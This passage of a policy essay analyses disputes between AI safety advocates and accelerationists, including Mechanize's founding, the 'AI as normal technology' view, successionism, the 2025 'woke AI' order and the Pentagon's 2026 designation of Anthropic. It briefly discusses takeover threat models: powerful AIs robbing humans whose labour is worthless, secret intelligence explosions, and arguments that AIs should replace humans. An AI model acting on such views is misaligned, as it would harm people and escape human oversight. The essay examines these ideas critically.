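One objection to this optimism is that full automation, the founders' own goal, would remove one of the protections that would make it safe. A common reason to expect powerful AIs to leave people alone is that they would gain more from trade than from theft. But if AI makes human labour worthless while people still own land and capital, people have less to offer in trade and robbing them becomes relatively more attractive. Humans have treated most other species in roughly this way. The founders can still appeal to other protections, such as law or AI systems that reliably do what people want, but then a lot depends on getting those right first.

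The second disagreement is about whether anyone can steer technology. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

As evidence, they argue that inventions arrive when conditions are ripe, whoever is working on them. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. As for bans, the founders concede that the United States held back nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and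 countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. The founders think AI that can do any job would be even harder to give up. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or let somebody else do it.

The essay's examples support a weaker claim than the one it makes. When Cortés landed in 1519, the Aztecs had no iron tools, which people in Eurasia had been making for well over two thousand years. The two civilizations may have been on the same path, but the difference in timing determined which of them survived. Eighty years after the first nuclear weapon, only nine countries have them, and several others could have built them but chose not to. The essay also admits that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology even if they can't forgo it, and delay is most of what AI safety advocates ask for.

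Another problem is that the founders also need the timing to be flexible. If nobody can change when full automation arrives, founding a company to accelerate it is pointless.

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the argument leaves out agency. He argues that humanity coordinates badly now but could improve, and that a civilization acting deliberately could choose its path through the possible technologies. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can at least change the order in which technologies arrive. Effective altruist writing calls this "differential technology development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Simultaneous discovery is weak evidence for the founders' claim that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. It shows that an invention was possible in a given year, but gives little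 evidence of what would have happened if the money had gone to something else first.

The remaining reason, and probably the most important, is the value of getting the benefits early. The founders expect medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people now alive, end chronic pain, and give people more control over their moods. Someone who thinks the danger is small and cares mainly about people now alive will see delay as very harmful, for the reasons in Bostrom's arithmetic.

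Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch but supports faster development, put this more bluntly than the founders did. He wants his friends and family to benefit, and for his older relatives it may matter a great deal whether the boom comes in ten years or twenty. He would refuse to wait a hundred years even if that cut the risk of AI turning out badly for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knows would be dead. He would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold. These answers are slightly odd together, since a hundredfold cut would lower the risk by less than one percentage point more than a cut to 1%, but he was describing a feeling most people share.

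### The charge of betrayal

Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement with "You are a traitor", Fortune reported. Another user thought the new company all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier AI work all along. Epoch wished the founders luck.

Effective altruists argued for weeks about the founding of Mechanize. Some thought that people who had drawn salaries from AI safety donors should not use what they had learned to make AI more capable. Others replied that Epoch had never clearly been a safety organisation, and that its research on trends was useful to anybody. Barnett denied using money that donors had given for slowing AI down, and said that Mechanize was a separate company which would make no meaningful use of Epoch's benchmarks or data. He still considered himself an effective altruist in the ways that mattered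 to him, and complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value in the movement. He compared his critics' behaviour to a cult's, then admitted that this had not helped.

The defence is stronger against the narrow charge of betrayal. Barnett's opinions were no secret, and nobody in the argument produced evidence that he had misused a grant. But the critics had a better complaint, that the company made trust harder. A funder who wants good forecasts should hire people who disagree with each other, including some who think the danger is exaggerated. After Mechanize, that funder has to wonder whether the sceptics will leave and build the technology the grant was supposed to help people understand.

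### Rejecting the shared forecast

In the same week that Mechanize launched, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". The paper rejects the premise shared by the founders and most of their critics. By "normal" Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will arrive at the pace at which institutions change, not that AI is minor.

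Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into useful products, then people and organisations rearrange their work around those products. The last step is usually slow. Factory owners needed decades to benefit much from electric motors, because the gains came only when they redesigned the buildings and the work. Hospitals and banks have good reason to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformation to take decades and many people's jobs to shift toward supervising AI.

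The Mechanize founders also expected in 2025 that the process would take roughly decades, so their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor isn't mainly about timing. The founders think the process will end with the full replacement of human workers, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, accelerationists have no reason to hurry toward a sudden age of abundance, and safety advocates have no reason to call for emergency powers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society should prepare to absorb many kinds of failure, and they oppose trying to restrict powerful models to a few trusted parties.

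In November 2025, these two published a joint article with *AI 2027*, whose scenario has AI overtaking human researchers within a few years. The two sides agreed on many points. They expected AI to behave as a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning roughly a system that can do everything people do, and agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so people should not let AI systems make important decisions alone or run critical infrastructure. Both sides supported transparency and audits for AI companies and more expertise inside governments, and thought that spreading AI through the economy was generally good. They wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view.

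Each side could accept the statement "If strong AGI came soon, it would be abnormal" without changing its view of when strong AGI will come. The shared recommendations are more substantial, because a government could act on them without settling the forecast. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil share far more of *AI 2027*'s picture of the future than Narayanan and Kapoor do, yet they set out to bring that future about sooner. Agreement about how much AI will change seems to be a poor guide to whether people can agree on what to do.

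### Whether the two camps are one ideology

Some critics would say that a move like Besiroglu's isn't a change of sides, because the two camps are on the same side. Torres made the best-known version of this claim in Truthdig, calling the camps' visions of the future "more or less identical". Torres placed effective altruism and accelerationism about an inch apart on an imagined map five feet across, with the researchers who study AI's present harms three feet away.

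Torres has a fair amount of evidence that the two sides share beliefs. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, argues that if people's lives are good enough, a civilization "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". Verdon wants humanity to spread through space and use ever more energy. Both men regard technological stagnation as a serious danger. Many thinkers on the safety side are also transhumanists, who want to use technology to turn humans into something greater and possibly non-biological. Verdon has said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things". Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group these ideas with several older ones under the acronym TESCREAL, and Torres is now founding an institute to oppose them (Torres, 2026, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*).

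In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology writer Molly White argues that effective altruism and accelerationism can both justify nearly anything a follower already wanted to do. An effective altruist can take a lucrative job at a dubious company in order to donate the salary, and an accelerationist can call any profitable product progress. White finds it suspicious that these philosophies so often leave their followers rich. She also argues that both camps' talk of an imminent godlike AI draws attention away from underpaid data workers and biased algorithms.

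A third version comes from inside AI safety. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks describes two kinds of "successionist", people who believe AIs should replace humans. Accelerationist successionists want to maximize intelligence and energy use, while utilitarian ones want to maximize wellbeing. By the utilitarians' theory, an AI should get a watt of power if it could turn it into more happiness than a human can. Hendrycks cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that considers a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. He thinks the utilitarians are the greater danger because they hold more senior jobs at AI companies and their view sounds kind. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) similarly complains that effective altruism is too close to the companies and too open to handing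 AI the future.

The two camps share ancestry, as the safety camp's Extropian beginnings and e/acc's borrowed name suggest. More recently, future accelerationists and safety researchers worked from the same data at Epoch. But people with shared origins and a shared interest in space settlement can still want different things to happen in the next ten years. Verdon and Yudkowsky may nearly agree about the very distant future, but they hold almost opposite views on whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence now. Narayanan and Kapoor fall somewhere between them on that question.

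The claim also obscures differences in what each group wants to survive. Verdon wants to protect "life itself, as a whole", which an AI civilization without humans could satisfy. Bostrom has written that it would be an existential catastrophe if machines replaced biological life and turned out not to be conscious. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many in the TESCREAL movement reject AI successors and want posthumans who are transformed versions of themselves. Torres finds little comfort in this, because ordinary humans disappear either way, but the difference matters a good deal for AI policy. Unlike people who are content with whichever intelligence wins, people who want to become posthuman need an AI that does what they ask, so they have a reason to wait until somebody knows how to build one.

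Successionists of either kind seem to be a minority, even by the figures Hendrycks uses. He relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, who thinks that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI would be morally better, and about 5% because it would be fitter. These are one researcher's guesses, but even if they are right and the two groups don't overlap, 85% belong to neither. Much of Hendrycks's evidence for utilitarian influence consists of marriages and shared houses among people at Anthropic and in effective altruism, and he concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. He worries about what they would do if they had to choose between human survival and a much happier universe. It is reasonable to ask them that, but the question isn't evidence of how they would answer. Hendrycks is also a leading figure in the safety camp, and he is campaigning against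 both kinds of successionist, so the camp can't simply consist of one kind or the other.

White's argument about money fits Andreessen. It also fits the founders of Mechanize, whose beliefs helped earn them a company worth half a billion dollars, although Barnett held his before there was a company to profit from. It explains much less about Elmore and Soares, who want the industry to stop.

### People who can change sides

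Mechanize serves only the accelerationists' purpose, though it could count as a joint institution under a literal reading of the four grades. An investor from effective altruism and an Anthropic employee invested in it alongside people who simply want AI sooner. Nobody in the safety camp got a slower timetable or a safety commitment in return. The founders don't seem to have given anything up either, since they were acting on opinions they already held.

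The shared forecast did allow people who doubted the danger to spend years at an institute that safety donors supported, doing work that both camps valued. That experience made them unusually well qualified to start an acceleration company when they left. The forecast also makes the opposite move possible, because an accelerationist who already expects AI to replace all human labour needs to change his mind only about the risk of takeover to become a very worried safety advocate.

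## Distrust of state censorship: the 2025 order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It was the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI, according to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025). Trump signed it at an event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast, All-In. He said there that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

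Accelerationists had complained about censorship for years, but in 2025 some of them helped write the government's rules on what a chatbot may say.

### The Gemini images

The order grew out of Google's release, in February 2024, of an image generator for its Gemini chatbot that got historical figures badly wrong. One user who asked for American Founding Fathers received portraits of Black, Asian and Native American men. Google took the tool down and fixed it. The company explained that such systems tend to favour lighter-skinned people without correction, and that it had overcompensated.

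Andreessen didn't accept that this was an accident. "It's 100% intentional", he said on a podcast that December, adding that large teams at AI companies write such policies down and build them into the systems. Google admits that it adjusted the pictures on purpose, so the two accounts differ only on whether anyone meant the adjustment to apply to George Washington. Probably nobody did, but Andreessen was right that companies make these choices where users can't see them.

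The episode also reduced trust in the word "safety", although the pictures endangered nobody. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that Gemini had stretched the definition of alignment and safety, and that this had probably made many people "super polarised against the whole concept". By the time of the order, Trump's supporters were complaining that safety guardrails censor conservative views, according to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*.

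Andreessen had another reason to connect AI safety with state control. In December 2024 he told the podcaster Bari Weiss that Biden administration officials had discouraged him, in meetings that spring, from funding AI start-ups. By his account, they expected the government to work closely with two or three large companies and protect them from competition. This is one side's recollection of private conversations, and it seems to conflict partly with a July 2024 report from Biden's Commerce Department, which advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. However, officials may well be blunter in private.

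The Spokesman-Review reported that in March 2025 House Republicans subpoenaed leading AI developers to find out whether they had colluded with the Biden administration to suppress right-wing speech. In July, Missouri's Republican attorney general opened an investigation into whether Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were training chatbots to give biased answers about Trump. He called the alleged bias a "new wave of censorship", although he was a state official investigating companies over what their products said about a politician.

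### Three rules for one prompt

People in this dispute use "safety" and "censorship" for three different things: preventing AI from helping to cause a catastrophe, content moderation (a company's decisions about what its own product will say), and the state dictating a model's opinions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Did COVID-19 escape from a laboratory, and how would a laboratory make a virus like it spread faster?"

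A rule against catastrophe affects only the second half of the question. The model should refuse to explain how to make a virus more contagious, whatever the answer to the first half and whichever party is in power.

A company that moderates its chatbot's content might have it avoid a disputed subject, set out the competing theories or add a warning. Users may find this patronising, but they can switch to a competitor with a different policy.

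If the state dictated the answer, officials would require the model to say that the virus escaped, or that it didn't. Switching to a competitor wouldn't help, because every company that obeyed would give the same answer, though the required answer could change after the next election.

Google's pictures were a case of bad content moderation. But the three aren't always easy to separate. A law against publishing dangerous biology still restricts what people may publish. Companies also use the same methods to make a model refuse dangerous requests and to shape its views. Some train their models on a "constitution", a written set of principles that can cover both bioweapons and race. Christopher Rufo, a conservative strategist who helped with the order, said he had helped to "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion).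 A conservative who distrusts the people writing these documents has some reason to distrust their safety rules too.

### What the order requires

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for any LLM the government buys:

1. Truth-seeking. The model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
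2. Ideological neutrality. The model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A model that followed the first principle would answer a question about the origin of COVID-19 by describing the evidence and stating what remains unknown. Almost anyone in either camp could accept that. The second principle is harder to accept because it treats one political side's ideas as the standard example of dogma. The order's preamble lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Psychologists study whether unconscious bias exists and how much it matters, so a model that accurately reported their findings could satisfy the first principle and still appear to violate the second.

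The order's enforcement terms are milder than its preamble suggests. A vendor can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives it before any user types), its specifications or its test results. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. It does not apply to models sold to private customers, on the ground that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how those models work.

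### How agencies have applied it

The White House budget office issued its guidance about three weeks after the 120-day deadline. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Russell Vought (2025), restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must now obtain from vendors a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also request system prompts, details of content filters, or the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of a model's answers to paired political questions. Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

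Most of the required material is documentation that developers usually write anyway. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance as too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, started out much tougher. Early in 2026 it drafted a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft gave DEI as an example of a prohibited dogma and let officials test models against undisclosed benchmarks. The firm also noted that state laws increasingly require companies to test AI for demographic bias, and that a federal official could treat this testing as prohibited ideology.

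A revised draft in June drew more than 75 comments. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, which sells software to the government, urged the GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were particularly worried about open and third-party models. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a company responsible for a model that somebody else had built. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model may have no relationship with the government and so couldn't meet the rule's obligations. These arguments were about who should be liable and would have applied equally to a rule with no political content.

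The final clause dropped most of the language about unbiased principles and the ban on building in partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor's bill for removing the model can't exceed 25% of the value of the affected order.

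But officials kept the right to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else they choose. They can also suspend a model at any time, whereas under the June draft a suspension would have lasted until the vendor fixed the problem. When the clause applies, it overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

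The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The next day the Pentagon, whose separate demands on Anthropic had caused a much larger fight, gave its buyers template language for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles". The templates still use that phrase, which the GSA had mostly abandoned three weeks earlier. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase.

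Nobody appears to have challenged the order in court. Senator Ed Markey called it "patently unconstitutional" on the day Trump signed it and urged Google's parent company to fight it. But a company has little reason to sue a large customer over a requirement it can mostly satisfy with paperwork, and the law generally gives the government more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. The closest ruling concerns a different order, which requires contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". In October 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to block that order because its critics hadn't shown that it probably violated free speech protections, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*.

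### Which accelerationists objected

Sacks celebrated the order, writing that the government would not be buying "WokeAI". He added that there was "only one person to call" for a definition of "woke", and that he had recommended Rufo. Rufo had campaigned against DEI at colleges, so the person Sacks recommended to define the term was a leading partisan in the dispute on which models were supposed to be neutral.

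Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now runs AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, made a better case for the order. He argued that it "doesn’t even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only requires developers to disclose one, which he called "pretty light touch". He rejected a comparison with China made by Jim Secreto, a former Biden official. Chinese regulators approve models before release and require companies to filter out subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, whereas Trump's order contains no list of forbidden answers.

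Chilson is right about how the order works, and Secreto conceded that the American method is softer. But Secreto worried that companies would censor themselves to keep federal money. The effect on the public depends partly on whether companies build a separate version for the government. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, suggested that they might build "anti-woke" versions for it, in which case everyone else's chatbot could stay as it was. If companies find it cheaper to maintain one version, the government's preferences will reach people who never agreed to them. Trump seemed to want that wider effect. At the signing he encouraged "all American companies", not just those that sell to agencies, to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology".

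R Street, a think tank that wants light regulation of AI, did object to the order. It welcomed the administration's AI Action Plan overall but warned that letting officials decide what counts as ideological bias, even if only for government contracts, "could set a dangerous precedent". It pointed out that the definition would change from one administration to the next. It also thought the order contradicted the administration's view that government should stay out of private platforms' decisions about speech.

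R Street's objection was limited. It doubted that the order conflicted with the First Amendment, since the order doesn't directly regulate how companies build models. It considered state laws a worse threat, especially a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, because they bind even private developers that don't sell to the government. It wanted Congress to override such laws, which most accelerationists already wanted.

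A fair test of consistency is to suppose that Biden had ordered agencies to avoid models that favour "dogmas such as climate denial", and that his AI adviser had asked an environmental campaigner to define the term. Sacks would surely have called it censorship. R Street's objection would apply equally to both orders. Chilson's defence could also apply to both, if he were willing to call the Biden version light touch. Andreessen's complaint about hidden overrides would justify making companies disclose their instructions, but it would not justify the government giving an official example of dogma, and doing so is hard to reconcile with his manifesto's opposition to "thought control".

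### Civil liberties groups and the safety camp

Civil liberties groups objected quickly. Nine days after the signing, the Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicted that the order would promote censorship. Brookings, a think tank, contrasted the order with Trump's earlier complaints that social media companies were silencing conservatives. The digital rights group EFF focused on discrimination, arguing that the administration was "all but requiring the use of biased models".

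Some of these critics care about racial bias in AI as well as free speech, so an accelerationist could suspect them of defending DEI. It is harder to suspect Greg Lukianoff of that. He runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the free speech group that Scott Alexander had donated to. Lukianoff objected, in remarks quoted by R Street, that the trouble always starts with "having the government decide what those principles mean in practice."

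The groups kept working on the contract clause after the publicity had faded. EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn jointly criticised the "unbiased AI principles" during the last round of comments. When the GSA removed most of them, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left "less opportunity for political weaponization". EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, was glad for the government to test models for bias, but she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and still feared it could become a pretext for refusing to work with a company.

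None of the four groups is an AI safety organisation. Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with the safety camp, did not immediately answer when the Associated Press asked about the order in July 2025, and neither did Google, Meta or Palantir. OpenAI said it believed ChatGPT already complied. This evidence is too limited to show that safety advocates as a group kept quiet, and many of them work on problems that have little to do with federal purchasing.

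Safety advocates did have a stake in the order. One clause has officials test for "safety" and "ideological content" together, which repeats the confusion that Buterin regretted after Gemini. But the disclosure rules could be useful to safety advocates. If developers had to reveal a model's system prompt and specifications, outsiders would be more likely to notice instructions to favour its maker or a politician. The accelerationists who were angry about Gemini wanted to see those instructions too. The two camps could have jointly called for companies to publish the instructions and for the government not to interfere with models' opinions. Instead, the pressure that softened the clause came from civil liberties groups worried about politics and from contractors worried about liability.

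## Government pressure on Anthropic in 2026

The 2025 order against "woke AI" required little more than paperwork from companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon made a much harder demand of Anthropic and punished the company for refusing. Accelerationists had warned for years that the state would bully AI companies, and the target was now the company most closely tied to the safety camp, so both camps had a reason to object.

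### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). For a while, Anthropic's Claude was the only leading AI model that the military could use on classified networks. The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which kill without a person making the decision.

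In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the change. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The demand matters even though the law already forbids a good deal of spying on Americans, because agencies can legally buy people's location data, browsing history and purchase records from commercial sellers. People's main protection is that nobody has time to read it all. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, made this point to Klein in the interview *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, saying that one intelligence agency would need eight million analysts to process what it collects in a year, and that AI could do their work. In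 *AI vs. the pentagon*, on jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun mentions reporting that the talks really broke down over a plan to analyse this kind of bulk data.

Scott Alexander described three threats in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. The Pentagon could cancel the contract, which he thought was its right. It could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Or it could call Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies, such as Huawei, that it suspected of spying or sabotage. The label treats Claude as too dangerous to use, even though using the Act would have treated it as essential to the military.

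Hegseth chose the label, and on February 27 he announced on X that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military and also host Claude for other customers, so Anthropic might not have survived such a ban, but Hegseth had no legal power to enforce it. The letter Anthropic received on March 4 applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

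OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the night of Hegseth's post. Altman said it kept the same two limits, but according to Sun, OpenAI let the Pentagon define what counted as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws, the procurement statute 10 USC 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Amodei said the procurement statute requires the Pentagon to use the least restrictive means of protecting its supply chain.

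In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the separate designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but Anthropic's other business can continue. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Anthropic said it was considering further review.

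Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude wouldn't do things the Pentagon thought it had paid for. The worry is understandable, and many safety advocates also fear the power of a company that can quietly change how an army's software behaves. But it is a reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic had never tried to prevent, and it applies equally to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

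### Who sided with Anthropic

Ball, who had recently worked for the administration, called Hegseth's move "attempted corporate murder". He didn't think fear of AI explained the administration's behaviour, and compared it to its treatment of universities and law firms.

AI safety writers objected just as strongly. Alexander supported Anthropic partly because he thinks the government shouldn't be able to ruin any company it dislikes, and partly because he considers Anthropic the most safety-conscious AI company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who believes superintelligence will kill everyone by default, wrote in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that Anthropic had only used "the right to say ‘no’ and take the consequences".

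An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the designation "a massive overreaction and a dark precedent" and described Anthropic as one of his favourite "accelerationist recursive self improvement labs". Microsoft's lawyers decided that the company could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) writes that OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of conservative technology experts also supported the legal case against the designation. He put opposition to the designation at something like 90% of the technology industry, which is presumably a guess.

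Much of this support was also self-interested. Microsoft sells Claude, and any company with a government contract could get the label next. OpenAI helped Anthropic in court after taking over the work Anthropic had lost. One of roon's readers argued that the Pentagon would probably have backed down if OpenAI had refused to deal with it, and roon answered, "this is possible, yes".

Anthropic's critics were a mixed group. The economics blogger Noah Smith called Hegseth "a thug" but thought the Pentagon was right, because a state can't give up its monopoly on force. If Anthropic built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, he wrote, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth". Mowshowitz replied that if anyone is close to building such a thing, the sensible response is to stop them. He also quoted the commenter Damon Sasi, who thought both sides were wrong because a private company shouldn't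 own such a machine and the government shouldn't respond by removing its safety limits.

Many safety advocates share Smith's fear of a company with that much power. The fear is less common among accelerationists, who usually expect competition to keep any one company from becoming that powerful.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Marc Andreessen wrote on Twitter that everyone who had been "in favor of government control of AI, is now opposed to" it. Rob Wiblin, who had spent years calling for more government oversight of AI companies, devoted a podcast episode recorded on March 25 to answering this charge and two related ones.

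Wiblin answers that Andreessen reduces many questions to whether the government should have more or less control. People who want the state involved in AI also care what it does. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from drivers. Likewise, wanting officials to oversee the training of frontier models doesn't commit anyone to letting them force a company to help with domestic surveillance.

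Wiblin admits that a good procedure can produce a bad result. Someone might believe that cities should make their own zoning decisions but live under a mayor who blocks all new housing. That person has to weigh the procedure against the harm, which Wiblin doesn't consider hypocritical. He suspects the debate became so abstract partly because "the government should have some influence over AI" is much easier to defend than what the Pentagon had done.

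Wiblin is right that there was no hypocrisy. Most safety proposals would have the government make AI companies more careful, whereas the Pentagon was demanding that one of them drop its precautions. Andreessen was also wrong about "every single person", because some safety advocates applauded a different order against Anthropic in June.

But Wiblin doesn't answer a better criticism, close to Andreessen's, that anyone who gives officials power over AI has to expect some of them to misuse it. If fire chiefs take bribes, that is a reason to give them less power, or at least to write the law more carefully. The dispute should probably reduce Wiblin's confidence in government oversight somewhat, but he defends the consistency of his views without discussing this. However, Hegseth used existing procurement laws that had nothing to do with AI safety, so defeating every safety bill would not have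 protected Anthropic.

Andreessen himself may have been inconsistent. In December 2024 he complained that Biden officials wanted to run AI through a few obedient companies. A threat to ruin a company that won't obey seems at least as bad, yet he mocked the people who objected to it. He didn't defend the Pentagon in that remark, though, and may have disliked both sides. Mowshowitz made the reverse accusation more generally, against people who had called even light safety bills an intolerable interference but were now relaxed about the government seizing control of a company's product. Ball wanted such people to admit that their argument implied nationalising the AI labs, and to say whether they would like that.

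The second charge was naivety. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that a company that compares its product to nuclear weapons must submit to the state or expect the state to destroy it. Wiblin replied that this may be a good prediction, but that a predictable abuse is still an abuse. He also doubted that the Pentagon was motivated by fear of private power. He argued that a government with that fear would have dealt with the whole industry and asked Congress for new laws, whereas Hegseth had singled out one company over a contract. That was a good reply in March, but by the end of June the administration was holding back OpenAI's models too, which made Thompson's prediction look better.

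Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made the third charge, that it is undemocratic for executives to restrict an elected government's military. He argued that even a rule against targeting civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and he doesn't want a supplier to make that decision. Wiblin accepted this as a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. He argued that elected leaders get to make decisions about defence, but that private citizens don't have to sell them whatever they want under threat of destruction. He also cited a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' limits on military use as to say that the military should use AI however it likes.

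### Whether safety advocates armed the Pentagon

*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, an essay from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, traces Anthropic's trouble to its own rhetoric. For years Anthropic and other labs compared AI to nuclear weapons and asked for controls to keep it out of the wrong hands. The essay argues that if AI really is that powerful, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does. The labs had assumed they would be the trusted guardians, and did not expect a government to accept that AI was so dangerous and then decide that they shouldn't be in charge of it. The essay also calls the nuclear comparison an attempt at regulatory capture, because controls on dangerous AI would have kept out the labs' competitors.

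The writer Rohit Krishnan put a similar argument to Ball on X. Ball answered that the officials involved "entirely and explicitly dismiss the language of ai safety", so it could hardly have inspired them. Krishnan said they only had to think the technology was useful and powerful, not believe in a machine god. Ball replied that this just meant anyone who builds something useful should expect the government to take it, which he said America is supposed to prevent.

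Ball's argument was the stronger one in the Pentagon's case. The dispute was over contract terms, and Judge Katsas accepted a fear that could apply to quite ordinary software, that a supplier might tamper with its product. Years of nuclear comparisons may have made the public readier to accept what Hegseth did, but it is hard to find evidence that they changed his decision.

The essay's argument applies much better to the Commerce Department's order three months later, because that order did result from a safety warning. In April 2026, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at hacking that it posed serious risks.

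### The June withdrawal

The Mythos announcement led to an executive order, which Trump signed on June 2. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Under that system, developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

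An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, had allowed 90 days. One assessment in the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called the final version a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration and a significant loss for the "Sacks/accelerationist wing". It also called the order a mistake that would lead to licensing.

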